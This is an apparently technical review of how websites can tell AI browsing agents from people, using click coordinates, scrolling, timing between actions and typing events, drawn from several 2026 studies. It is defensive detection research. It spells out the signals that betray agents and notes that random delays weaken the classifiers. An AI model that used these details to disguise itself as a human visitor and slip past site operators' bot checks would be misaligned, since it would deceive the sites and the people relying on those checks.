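When the pointer jumps to its target, the click positions are most of the evidence left of its route. The way these systems work suggests that an agent's clicks might fall on a regular grid or unusually close to the centers of buttons, but the 2026 experiments include no reported test of either pattern.

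Clicks could fall on a grid because of the coordinate conversion that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend for scaled-down screenshots. If the screenshot has half the display's width and height, the harness doubles the model's whole-number coordinates, so both coordinates of every click are even. The browser's toolbar may shift the coordinates so that one or both are always odd, but the grid's two-pixel spacing remains.

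A person's clicks should land on odd and even pixels about equally often, so about 1 in 4 should have two even coordinates. The chance of ten such clicks in a row is about one in a million. A website that knew what spacing to look for could therefore detect the grid in a fairly short session.

Normalized coordinates would have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives horizontal positions on a scale from 0 to 999, whatever the width of the screen. On a page 1,920 pixels wide, neighboring values are 1.92 pixels apart, so after rounding, the model can click on only 1,000 of the 1,920 pixel columns.

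In practice, the grid could easily disappear. Browsers report positions to a page in CSS pixels, and on a high-resolution display one CSS pixel can span several physical ones. A laptop screen 2,880 physical pixels wide may appear to web pages as 1,440 pixels wide. If the model clicks at 640 on a half-size screenshot, the harness doubles this to 1,280, and the browser converts it back to 640 for the page. The grid is also absent if the harness uses full-size screenshots or sets the browser window to the size the model handles best.

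Clicks near the center of a button would have a different cause. A model has to output a single point, and the center is the safest choice, while a person can click anywhere inside the button.

Clicks at the exact center of an element, however, may be better evidence of an agent that selects elements by reference. Its software can calculate the center from the element's dimensions, as Playwright does in the earlier fixed-script example. A model that works from a screenshot has to estimate the position and will often be a few pixels off. Hybrid agents could produce both patterns in one session, depending on whether the model chose a tagged element or a coordinate for each click.

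The closest published evidence comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues. When they added random delays between actions and retrained their classifier on the delayed sessions, it relied less on timing and more on other features, including how widely the clicks were spread. Since the models shared a harness, this suggests that they differ in where they click. But the spread of clicks depends largely on which links and buttons a model chooses, so it is weak evidence of where the model clicks within each one.

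The team has released its recordings, which include click coordinates, so other researchers could check whether the clicks fall on a grid. To check whether they land at the centers of elements, researchers would also need each element's position and size at the moment of the click, but the paper mentions only the element's type.

### People who leave no pointer path

Some people interact with a page so little that they resemble agents. Akamai found that the people its model wrongly flagged tended to have opened a page, clicked one link and left. Someone who clicks "next" through a photo gallery may not move the mouse at all, because the button stays under the pointer. These visitors do use a mouse, and a longer visit would probably show that they are human.

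Phone users leave no pointer path because a finger has no position until it touches the screen. After a tap, browsers generally also fire mouse events to support pages designed for a mouse. The page receives `mousemove`, `mousedown`, `mouseup` and `click` in quick succession at one point, the same sequence Wang and colleagues recorded from their agents. A website that logged only mouse events could mistake a large share of its visitors for agents.

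Touch events such as `touchstart` and `touchend` normally resolve the confusion, since an agent that controls a desktop browser with mouse commands doesn't produce them. For agents that operate phones, tap length may help. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) found that human taps last 0.05 to 0.10 seconds, while these agents' taps last almost no time.

Many people with limited vision or movement also browse without a mouse. A keyboard user presses Tab to reach a link and Enter to open it, and the browser fires `click` without any preceding pointer movement. The key presses usually show that the click came from the keyboard. But a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, may intercept those keys for its own commands, so the page receives little besides the `click`.

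Voice control can resemble an agent's behavior even more closely. When the user says "click Submit", the software may activate the button directly, or it may jump the pointer to the button and click. Some programs lay a numbered grid over the screen and let the user choose a square by its number, so clicks at regularly spaced points could also come from a person.

None of the 2026 experiments reports results for people who browse in these ways, so the experiments' error rates don't show how often a rule against pointer jumps would block someone who depends on a screen reader or voice control.

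## Scrolling and the route through a page

On most pages, much of the content lies below the window. How an agent reaches it depends on whether it works from an image of the page or from the page's structure.

### Why a screenshot agent scrolls in steps

A screenshot agent has no coordinates for a button below the window, so it has to scroll and take another screenshot before it can click. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), the agent sees a window 1,280 pixels wide and 1,200 pixels high, and each scroll moves the page by 600 pixels, so half of each new screenshot repeats the previous one.

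Suppose a button is 3,100 pixels from the top of the page. With those settings, the agent needs four scrolls, each followed by a screenshot, before the button appears. If an agent reads the DOM and the button is already listed there, its software can make the browser scroll the button into view. The page then moves once, by about 2,500 pixels if the button ends up in the middle of the window. This scroll may happen without a separate command from the model, because Playwright's click command automatically scrolls to the element.

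This shortcut can fail on the many feeds that load more items only when the visitor nears the bottom, because an agent can't jump to an item that isn't in the DOM yet. Pages that move cause a different problem for screenshot agents. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, warn developers about shifting layouts and fluid motion. If the harness takes a screenshot while the page is still moving, the button will be somewhere else by the time the agent clicks.

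### Wheel events, steps and jumps

A harness can carry out a scroll request by sending wheel input or running a script that moves the page. The table shows what a page could record as four visitors scroll to the button in the example. The person's positions are illustrative.

| Visitor | `wheel` events | `scroll` events | Page positions, in pixels | Between stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a mouse wheel | Many | Many, as the page glides | 700, 1,900, 1,600, 2,400 | Pauses of varying length |
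| Screenshot agent, wheel input | One or a few per step | One or more per step | 600, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 | A round of the agent loop |
| Screenshot agent, script | None | One per step | 600, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 | A round of the agent loop |
| Agent that selects the element | None | One | About 2,500 | No stops on the way |

If a scroll produces only one event, its first and last events are the same, so its duration is zero.

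People can also scroll without a wheel by swiping on a touchscreen, pressing Page Down, dragging the scroll bar or clicking a link that jumps to a heading further down the page. Missing `wheel` events are therefore only weak evidence of an agent.

Choudhary and colleagues report that `wheel` events were missing from all 1,025 of their Claude sessions, and they attribute this to Playwright. That explanation is doubtful because Playwright has a command that sends wheel input. Their list of recorded events includes `scroll` but not `wheel`, so their recorder may not have listened for `wheel` events. They also describe the time between the agent's scrolls as highly regular, but they can't compare this timing with people's because the people in their CAPTCHA data didn't scroll.

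The Davis, Amherst and Oxford papers don't list `wheel` among their events either. How often agents' scrolls come with wheel events is still unknown, although a website could measure it with one extra listener.

### Jumps and bursts in the FP-Agent recordings

Wang and colleagues plotted the distance and duration of each burst of scrolling. All seven agents scrolled in discrete steps rather than smoothly as people do, but they did so in two ways.

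Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to a scroll position and returned to nearly the same positions across runs. Atlas, Comet, ChatGPT agent and Claude's Chrome extension made a series of shorter scrolls, as if checking the page a piece at a time. Browser Use used both long jumps and shorter scrolls.

The jumps cluster at certain distances, which distinguishes the two patterns more clearly than duration does, because many of the short moves also took zero time. These clusters showed up across more than 300 runs of each task on pages with a fixed layout. The owner of a checkout form could look for them, but they would be much harder to find on a news site whose front page changes every hour.

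Wang and colleagues infer that jumps come from reading the DOM and bursts from relying on screenshots. Skyvern's source code supports the inference about jumps, since it uses Playwright's standard method of scrolling to an element. But Skyvern's model also receives screenshots, so its jumps mainly show how its software performs a click. Browser Use reads the DOM and still scrolls in bursts, which weakens the inference about bursts. A jump is thus fairly good evidence that the software selected an element by reference, while a burst is weaker evidence that the model works from screenshots.

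The differences from people are substantial, but the distributions overlap. The team measured the differences with the rank-biserial correlation, *r*, which is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values and 1 if every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. The students' scrolling lasted longer than that of most agents (*r* = 0.67) and covered more distance (*r* = 0.39). The chance that a random value from the students exceeds one from the agents, counting ties as half, is (1 + *r*)/2. That is about 84 percent for duration and 70 percent for distance, so a website that judged visitors by scroll distance alone would make many mistakes.

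ChatGPT agent was the exception, scrolling farther and for longer than the students (*r* = 0.35). If one of its values were compared with a student's at random, the agent's would be higher about two times in three. The way the agent displayed pages may explain part of the extra scrolling. Its browser reported a screen 1,280 pixels wide and unusually large font measurements, which Wang and colleagues think may indicate enlarged text. Larger text on a fairly narrow screen makes a page taller, so there is more to scroll. The team did not test this explanation, which accounts for the distance more easily than the duration.

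The students' scroll durations varied more than any agent's. Their scroll distances varied more than those of four agents, but not more than those of Manus, Skyvern and ChatGPT agent.

### Measuring a route

Akamai describes agents as purposeful in reference to their mouse events, but an agent whose pointer goes straight to each target could still take a roundabout route through a website. Lugoloobi and colleagues define several measures of the route itself. The examples in the table are invented.

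| Measure | Definition | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll reversals | Changes of direction in the sequence of scroll depths | Depths of 20, 45, 70, 40 and 55 percent give 2 | Doesn't show why the visitor turned back |
| Scroll depth | Deepest point reached, as a percentage of page height; also the mean over all scroll events | The same depths give a maximum of 70 and a mean of 46 percent | Depends on the height of the page and the window |
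| Actions per page | All recorded events divided by the number of distinct pages | 30 events on 3 pages give 10 | Counts every key press, so a long search query raises it |
| Link-click ratio | Clicks on links divided by all clicks | 3 of 4 clicks give 0.75 | Leaves out buttons that lead to other pages |
| Back-button use | Share of page changes that come with a `popstate` event | 1 of 5 changes gives 0.2 | Misses many ordinary uses of the back button |

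The last weakness could be serious because an agent could go back from one Wikipedia article to another without adding to the measure. Browsers generally fire `popstate` when a visitor moves through the history of a single loaded document, as in a web app that changes its content without reloading, but each Wikipedia article is a separate document.

The Oxford team used these measures to tell models apart, and its paper doesn't report typical values for them. The data include no human sessions, so they can't show whether agents explore less than people. They do suggest that the models differ from each other, because the link-click ratio also gained weight in the classifier retrained on delayed sessions. The claim that "agents do not explore" may therefore be true of only some models.

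### Do agents explore?

*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) compared GPT and Gemini models with people on user-interface tasks. The models finished more tasks, took fewer steps and stayed closer to the correct path. However, 6 of the 10 people ran into difficulties, so some of their extra steps probably came from being lost rather than from curiosity.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser Use, along with OpenAI's Operator, on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. In one test, the researchers placed an offer for a combined digital and print subscription one window height below the visible area. None of the agents retrieved it. Instead, the agents settled for the first partly relevant offer, a habit the researchers call satisficing.

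The team then hid a discount code on the tenth page of an endless feed and told the agents to find it, but none did. Gemini scrolled down 0.7 times per run on average, GPT-4o 0.8 times and Claude 2.5 times, and no run had more than five scrolls. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the numbers are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The study also didn't compare the agents with people, many of whom would give up long before the tenth page.

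In some runs, the agent scrolled only a little way down a page but kept looking by moving on to other URLs or subpages, which a measure of scroll depth would miss.

In the same study, one discount code was on the third slide of a rotating banner. Operator, a screenshot-driven agent, used the banner's controls to explore the slides and found the code in every trial. Claude, working through Browser Use, also found it every time, but only because it was slow enough to still be on the page when the slide appeared.

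Screenshot agents also have a practical reason to backtrack. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, the agent scrolls through a list of products, then clicks its choice using coordinates in the current window. If it reaches the bottom and prefers a product near the top, it has to scroll back up. On a website, that reversal might look like human indecision, although the agent's design requires it. An agent that selects elements by reference could choose the same product without scrolling back step by step.

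Agents often stop early, and they may take fewer wrong turns than people on simple tasks. But ChatGPT agent's long scrolls and Operator's use of the banner show that some agents do explore, so site owners can't assume that a visitor who looks around is human.

### What comes from the prompt

An agent's route also depends on what its user asked for. In FP-Agent, the shopping prompt told agents to add the first three results to the cart and then stop, even if they had made a mistake. An agent that followed it had no reason to compare products or go back.

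The Oxford team's prompts gave agents more freedom. For the Amazon tasks, the team told agents to browse freely, add promising items to the cart and remove them if they found better ones. Any model might well return to the search results often under that prompt. The team also found that prescribing a fixed browsing procedure in the prompt changed agents' behavior enough to make a classifier less accurate if it had been trained without that prompt.

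MARK shows how easily a prompt's effect can be mistaken for a feature of an agent's design. The revised paper adds ChatGPT to the list of agents that skipped the delay page, the last of the seven, along with Claude, Gemini and Skyvern. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a "plan-first" approach, in which agents list the pages they will visit before they start and are most likely to drop the last one. They describe AutoGen and Browser Use as closer to deciding one step at a time.

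But the prompt supplied the list of pages, so following it isn't evidence of planning. Since the instructions also kept agents and people from returning to a page, the experiment can't show whether agents naturally backtrack less than people.

The four agents may not have skipped the last page. The paper's analysis of request headers counts 210 page requests for each agent, or seven pages in each of 30 runs. The agents may have opened the last page without interacting with it, or the logging script may have lost their actions. The script normally sends its data when a visitor leaves the page, so it might not have had time to send it if the harness shut the browser down abruptly after the last page. The server's request log and the harness's record of its actions could show which explanation is right.

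The newspaper experiment separates the effects of prompt and model most clearly, because Nitu and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the website and harness the same. With the first prompt, none of the agents retrieved the subscription offer below the visible area. When told to browse the site for any available discount codes, Claude found the offer in 8 of 10 runs, Gemini in 1 and GPT-4o in none. The new instruction made a large difference for Claude, but Gemini's single success could easily be chance. All three models worked through Browser Use with the same prompt, so the gap between Claude and the other two most likely comes from the models.

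## Pauses between actions

After each round of the agent loop, the agent does nothing on the page until the harness has taken a new screenshot and the model has chosen its next action. This pause usually lasts several seconds. People also pause, but for different reasons, so the pattern of pauses can help a website distinguish agents from people and sometimes identify the model.

### The pause as a sum

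The pause between the last event of one round and the first event of the next has five parts:

pause = settling + capture + upload + inference + execution

Settling is the time the harness waits for the page to respond to the previous action. Capture is taking the screenshot, and upload is sending it to the model provider. Inference is the time the model takes to process its input and write a reply. Execution is the time the harness takes to turn that reply into mouse or keyboard input.

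Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, measured most of these parts on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks for agents. In OSWorld's own software, a click came with a fixed wait of 2.0 seconds, a screenshot request of 0.3 seconds and 0.2 seconds for the click itself. The team also timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. It took 89.5 seconds per task on average, of which 12.7 seconds went to performing actions and returning screenshots. The other 76.8 seconds went to the model and the agent's own software. With an average of 5.86 rounds per task, that is about 13.1 seconds per round. This figure includes the upload, which the team did not time separately. The sum for one click is then

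2.0 + 0.3 + 13.1 + 0.2 = 15.6 seconds

The typical pause is probably somewhat shorter, because part of the model's time falls before the first action and after the last one. If the model writes one extra reply per task, the model's share of each round drops to about 11 seconds.

Uploading the screenshot probably adds little to the pause. A one-megabyte screenshot takes 0.4 seconds to upload over a home connection that sends 20 megabits per second, and less from a data center.

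The total time per step differs widely between systems. *UI-Mate* (2026) reports a median of 3.0 seconds per step for an agent tuned for speed, with 2.1 seconds for the model call. In *PastForward* (2026), the model ran on a phone, so there was nothing to upload. A step took 11.1 seconds on average: 2.6 for processing the input, 6.0 for writing the reply and 2.5 from the action to the next screen.

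Waiting for the interface to settle can also take up much of the pause. *WaitLens* (2026) examined software-testing agents whose harness waited 20 seconds after every click. This wait made up 42 percent of the measured time, which implies about 47 seconds per click. On average, the app had already been ready for 12.6 of the 20 seconds.

A fixed wait after each action also sets a minimum for the pause. In the *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) experiments, the harness waited 3 seconds, so even a fast model could not start its next round sooner. These waits are settings in benchmarks and test tools, and commercial agents may use shorter ones.

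### The same total time with a different rhythm

Two agents can take the same time to complete a task and still have quite different pauses between actions. The table uses OSWorld averages from Aggarwal and colleagues, and its last two columns are ratios of those averages.

| Model and reasoning effort | Seconds per task | Rounds with actions | Seconds per round | Actions per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
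| Claude Opus 5, low | 85.9 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 127.1 | 16.6 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 89.5 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 443.7 | 11.7 | 37.9 | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by less than 4 seconds per task. But Claude worked in about 14 short rounds, usually with one or two actions each, while GPT-6 Astra worked in about six long rounds with three or more. On a website, Claude's visit would look like a steady series of small steps, while GPT-6 Astra's would show long pauses between bursts of activity.

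The table compares complete agents, because each model ran through its developer's own interface or reference software. The numbers come from desktop tasks, so they are only a rough guide to pauses on websites.

### Do later pauses get longer?

An agent's pauses may grow longer during a session because each request to the model often includes the screenshots and reasoning from earlier rounds, so the model has more to process each time.

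Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, measured how long two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, spent on each part of 39 OSWorld tasks. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. At each step, both agents called large models to plan the next action and then either to judge the candidates or to review the result. These calls took up 87 percent of Agent S2's time and 97 percent of GTA1's. Taking screenshots and performing actions together took 3 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

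The speeds in that study are out of date. Agent S2 needed more than 40 minutes for one 50-step task, or about 48 seconds per step. The growth in time per step may also be weaker now. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at high effort on OSWorld and on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The number of rounds rose from 6.5 to 51.3, but the average round only lengthened from 15.5 to 17.8 seconds. This is weak evidence at best, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. Possible explanations include providers reusing earlier processing of the same text and harnesses dropping old screenshots.

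Extracting the page structure can also lengthen the pause. When Abhyankar and colleagues gave Agent S2 the accessibility tree alongside screenshots, generating the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on the application. Those were desktop programs, and a web page's tree may take much less time. Still, a hybrid agent isn't necessarily quicker than one that uses only screenshots.

### Screenshots follow actions, not a clock

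*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) explains that the agent takes one screenshot per action. The paper also describes a periodic stream with one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds, which may suggest a fixed interval, but the 3 to 5 seconds are the time needed for inference, execution and a short wait. An agent with a slower model would take screenshots less often.

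Developers' documentation supports this account. In the loops that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, the application captures the screen after performing the model's actions. Aggarwal and colleagues' example code likewise requests a screenshot, gets a list of actions from the model, performs them and starts again. UI-Mate's software also waits for the interface to settle before the next capture. The model may request a second screenshot without acting in between, for example when a page is still loading, but that capture also depends on the model's decision rather than a fixed schedule.

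A few harnesses monitor the screen continuously. Li and Shi built one that checks it about three times a second and ignores a frame if less than 1 percent of the pixels have changed. It passes up to five of the remaining frames to the model at the next step. NightWatch, the system in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), uses a fast visual model to monitor the screen between steps. Aggarwal and colleagues' high-speed harness keeps an up-to-date image of the screen in memory, but the main model receives an image only when the agent requests one.

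A website can't observe the agent's screenshots, so it has to infer the loop from the input events it records. An agent like GPT-6 Astra might click a search box, enter some text and press Enter within a fraction of a second, then send no input for about 15 seconds before another burst. If the harness uses a fixed wait of 2 seconds, few intervals should fall between a few tenths of a second and 2 seconds, because intervals within a burst are shorter and those between bursts are longer. People's intervals are more likely to fall in that range.

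### Timing as a sign of the model

Timing was the strongest clue to a model's identity in the Oxford experiment. Lugoloobi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's prediction among its features, to find out what their classifier relied on. On the Wikipedia questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, three of the most important features were:

- the standard deviation of the inter-event intervals, which measures how much they vary
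- the average interval between clicks
- the time from the start of the session to the first event

The models shared a harness, so its fixed waits were the same for each. Differences in their pauses therefore came mainly from the speed of the model and its servers, and from what the model chose to do in each round. The time to the first event may be an especially direct measure of speed because the model has no history to process yet, although it also includes the website's load time.

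A simplified calculation shows why the standard deviation may be so useful. Suppose a share *p* of the intervals are pauses of length *L*, and the rest are short enough to count as zero. The mean interval is then *pL*, and the standard deviation is *L*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Suppose also that each action produces one event and that the round lengths are those in the table above.

| Model | *L* | *p* | Mean interval | Standard deviation |
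|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 6.1 s | 0.59 | 3.6 s | 3.0 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 15.3 s | 0.31 | 4.7 s | 7.0 s |

The means differ by only about 30 percent, but GPT-6 Astra's standard deviation is more than twice as large. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested earlier models, and real typing produces many events per action, so the exact values would be different. The mechanism should be the same, because the standard deviation reflects both pause length and how actions are grouped.

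The random delays that the team added between actions sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained only on sessions without them.

### The model or the software that serves it?

If timing is so important, the classifier might be recognizing the servers instead of the model. The same model can respond faster or slower depending on its inference engine, the software that loads it and processes requests. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GLM-4.6V, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, with Browser Use as the harness. They then trained a classifier on sessions from one engine and tested it on sessions from the other. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and guessing among three models would score about 0.33.

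| Training sessions | Test sessions | All features | Timing only | Other behavior only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | SGLang | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.702 |
| SGLang | vLLM | 0.829 | 0.802 | 0.727 |
| Both | SGLang | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.706 |
| Both | vLLM | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.735 |

The classifier still identified the models well after the engine changed, so it had not merely learned to recognize the engine. The engine did have some effect. Training on both engines raised the timing-only scores by about 0.09 and 0.13 but hardly changed the scores based on other behavior. Better training data alone should have raised both sets of scores, so it seems more likely that each engine noticeably shifts the timing of the same model.

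The test was also fairly easy, because the three models differ greatly in size and so may well run at different speeds on any engine. GLM-4.6V has 106 billion parameters and GLM-4.6V-Flash has 9 billion, while Gemma-4-26B uses only 4 billion of its 26 billion at a time. Two models of similar size and design would be a harder test.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the type of GPU or the location of the servers, and they couldn't run the test on Claude, GPT or Gemini, which outside researchers can use only through a provider. Aggarwal and colleagues note that their timings reflect conditions at the providers during the experiment. Timings that a website recorded for a model one month could be out of date the next, even if the model had not changed.

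### The pacing of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and AutoGen

Kang and colleagues describe four rhythms in their MARK experiment. In their revised paper, the three companies' agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol.

- **Claude** sent requests quickly and was the most consistent from one run to the next.
- **Gemini** was slower, but its requests were evenly spaced.
- **ChatGPT** sent short bursts of requests separated by long pauses. Seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the others. The researchers suspect that the agent was waiting for confirmation or reasoning for longer.
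- **AutoGen** had the longest average interval between events on the page, which Kang and colleagues attribute to a separate model call for each action.

ChatGPT's bursts resemble GPT-6 Astra's pattern on OSWorld, although the model and the tasks were different. However, ChatGPT's bursts consist of network requests, and page loading may cause some of them. When a visitor opens a page, the browser also requests the scripts and other files the page needs, so one action can produce several requests at once. ChatGPT's short average interval between page events is better evidence that its actions came in quick succession.

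A weakness of that average is that it also depends on how an agent enters text. Suppose an agent performs ten actions, 5 seconds apart. If each action produces one event, the average interval is 5 seconds. If one of the actions types 40 characters and each key press counts as an event, the same 45 seconds contain 48 intervals, and the average falls to 0.9 seconds. AutoGen, unlike the other three, pressed almost no keys, so its long average could come largely from the missing key presses rather than a slower loop.

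A better comparison would measure only the time between separate actions, not the intervals within typed text. The classifier could still use the simpler average to recognize AutoGen, but that average is a poor measure of how long AutoGen's model takes to respond.

### Blindness between screenshots

An agent that receives one screenshot per round can miss anything that appears and disappears between captures. Li and Shi describe such agents as blind between screenshots. Typical examples of what they miss are short animations and toasts, which are small notices such as "Item added" that disappear by themselves.

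If a toast notification appears at a random moment and stays for 3 seconds, the chance that a screenshot captures it is 3 divided by the number of seconds between screenshots. With the round lengths in the table above, the chance is about 49 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 20 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The timing is more predictable if the agent's own click triggers the toast. A harness that waits 2 seconds before each screenshot will miss every toast that disappears after 1.5 seconds and capture every one that stays for 4 seconds.

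Aggarwal and colleagues recorded a clear example with their high-speed harness, which can return a screenshot within a few hundredths of a second. GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, but the screenshot was taken before the dialog appeared. The agent only requested another screenshot, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the dialog, whereas a person watching the screen would have noticed it almost at once.

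Li and Shi provide broader evidence with DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks involving content such as rotating product reviews, live dashboards, brief notices and speech. They gave the agents frames captured between steps, transcripts of any speech, and the model's written notes on what had changed. This raised success rates by up to 48 percentage points without retraining the models.

These gains overstate how much agents lose between screenshots, because some of them came from the speech transcripts. Li and Shi also found that the extra frames helped most after the model had turned them into written notes, so the improvement partly reflects better memory. Adding the frames made Gemini 3 Flash perform worse.

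MARK's delay page, where a confirmation appeared 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click, could have tested this on a website. If a harness captured the screen 2.3 seconds after the click, its first screenshot would have shown the confirmation about half the time. But Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern had no recorded interactions with the page, so it provides no evidence of whether they would have noticed the confirmation. AutoGen and Browser Use interacted with it, but neither works mainly from screenshots.

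A website could test for this blindness between screenshots by briefly showing a notice with a button, such as "Undo", and recording whether the visitor clicks it. Ignoring the notice would be weak evidence of an agent, since people often ignore notices too. A quick click would be more informative, because an agent whose rounds take 6 seconds can't respond to an unexpected notice within one second. The visitor would probably be a person, or an agent that monitors the screen continuously or has access to the page's code.

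Clicks on outdated positions may be a better sign of an agent. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* points out that the screen can change between the screenshot and the action. The agent may then click the empty spot where a button was several seconds earlier. People also click the wrong thing when a page shifts, but usually only if it shifts just before the click. None of the three university experiments reports testing this.

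### Why a long pause proves little

People commonly pause for 15 seconds between actions. Reading a 60-word paragraph at 240 words a minute takes that long. People also pause to compare prices in another tab, look for a credit card or talk to someone in the room.

Some of these gaps occur because the visitor has switched to another tab. Browsers fire a `visibilitychange` event when this happens, so a website can leave out the time that its page was hidden. But the event doesn't fire when a person only looks away from the screen.

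In MARK's results, people were the hardest group to recognize from the timing of network requests alone. Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of 0.542 for people, compared with 0.949 for ChatGPT and at least 0.90 for Claude and Gemini. One reason may be that the 30 human sessions came from 30 different people, while each agent's 30 sessions came from the same software.

A repeated pattern is stronger evidence than the length of any one pause. A person filling in a form tends to pause longer at a difficult question than at a box for a first name. An agent that works one field at a time needs a new screenshot and model call for each field, so its pauses may be similar. A website could compare the pauses with the difficulty of each field, but it would need a form with enough fields to show a pattern. An agent that fills in the whole form after one screenshot and one model call would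 leave only one pause to measure.

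## Text entry and injected input events

How an agent fills a text field is one of the best clues to which agent it is. Some agents paste, some press keys a few milliseconds apart, and some change the field's contents without keyboard input. Four of the five most important features in Wang and colleagues' classifier describe typing.

### Four ways to fill a field

| Method | Main events on the page | Agents in FP-Agent |
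|---|---|---|
| Paste shortcut | `keydown` for Ctrl and V, `paste`, `input`, two `keyup` events | ChatGPT agent |
| Programmatic paste event | `paste`, with no press of the V key | Atlas, Comet |
| Change event alone | `change` | Claude's Chrome extension, by default |
| Injected keystrokes | `keydown`, `input` and `keyup` for each character | Browser Use, Manus, Skyvern in part, and Claude on request |

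ChatGPT agent pressed Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. In other sessions the browser reported Linux, so the supposed Macs were probably Linux machines too. A website can check whether the shortcut fits the reported operating system without measuring timing. Castle, a fraud-detection company, found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's agent mode, where the browser could report one platform name to the page and another to a web worker (a background script).

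The agent held its keys down for 66.58 milliseconds on average, not far below the students' 97.48. This average doesn't measure typing speed, because it combines long presses of Ctrl with short presses of V. Ctrl goes down before V and comes up after it. If the agent pressed only those two keys, the standard deviation of 34.46 milliseconds implies about 90 to 100 milliseconds for Ctrl and 30 to 40 for V.

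Atlas and Comet appeared to fire the paste event from software. On Windows, Comet first pressed Ctrl+A to select the field's contents, probably to overwrite them, and held the keys for only 2.97 milliseconds on average. A paste event created by a script doesn't insert any text, so the agent's software or the page's own code has to do that separately.

Claude's extension normally produced a single `change` event. When a script sets a field's value, the browser fires neither `input` nor `change`, so the software has to create an event for the page to respond to the new text. A person's edit would also fire `input`, so a text field that changes without an `input` event is good evidence of software, though not necessarily of an agent.

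If a text has more than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 directly and types the rest. Wang and colleagues found this rule in Skyvern's source code, and their recordings match it. For a 300-character forum reply, the page would record about 21 `input` events if the direct insertion produces one, while a person typing the same reply would produce at least 300.

### The same product can type in different ways

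When the forum prompt ruled out pasting, only Claude changed its method. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet kept pasting, possibly because their harnesses carry out every request to type as a paste. Claude's extension evidently had another method available besides pasting.

Kang and colleagues recorded their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents entering text one character at a time, unlike the agents with the same names in the other study. The 40 to 70 key presses across the three email pages average 13 to 23 per page, about the length of an email address. The two studies' results don't conflict, since their harnesses differed.

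Skyvern's results are harder to explain. Kang and colleagues recorded almost no key presses from it, but under the 20-character rule it should have typed most or all of each email address. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. A website using Skyvern's typing pattern from one study to detect it could have missed it in the other.

The model also affects which keys an agent presses. After Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their classifier on sessions with random delays, it relied more on the share of structural keys, presumably keys such as Enter and Tab.

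### Typing speeds

The table gives average latencies in milliseconds from FP-Agent, with standard deviations in parentheses. The last column is the sum of the two averages.

| Typist | Inter-key latency | Hold latency | Time per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's extension, on request | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.94 (0.24) | 1.5 |
| Browser Use | 5.31 (0.19) | 10.19 (0.90) | 15.5 |
| Skyvern | 9.52 (0.81) | 11.33 (0.56) | 20.9 |
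| Manus | 1.39 (0.21) | 52.92 (0.53) | 54.3 |
| Students | 120.43 (78.74) | 97.48 (27.13) | 217.9 |

The inter-key latency must run from the release of one key to the press of the next, because Manus holds each key for 53 milliseconds but has an inter-key latency of only 1.4 milliseconds. Adding the hold time and the inter-key latency therefore gives the approximate time per character. The students needed about 22 seconds to type 100 characters, or 55 words per minute at five characters per word, while Claude would need about 0.15 seconds for the same number of characters.

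The time between keys separated the students from the agents completely (*r* = 1.00), and hold latency separated them almost completely (*r* = 0.98). A website shouldn't rely on average hold latency alone, because Manus averaged 53 milliseconds, which is plausible for a person. However, its hold times had a standard deviation of only about half a millisecond, while the students' varied about 50 times as much.

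Some of these numbers may come from a setting in the harness. Skyvern's code has a delay of 10 milliseconds. Playwright's typing command puts its delay between the press and release of each key, although Wang and colleagues interpret Skyvern's delay as the time between keys. A delay between press and release would explain why Skyvern held its keys for 11.33 milliseconds even though its code has no separate setting for hold time. A delay of 50 milliseconds in the same command could produce a pattern like Manus's.

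The frequency of deletions does little to distinguish agents from students. Delete keys made up 7 percent of Manus's keystrokes and 2 percent of Skyvern's, and the students used delete and backspace at comparable rates. The agents differed from the students in when they deleted text. Manus pressed delete before filling a field, probably to clear it. Skyvern typed a text, deleted all of it and typed something with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have been trying out several versions from the model.

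### Browser Use: 18 milliseconds in the code, 5 on the page

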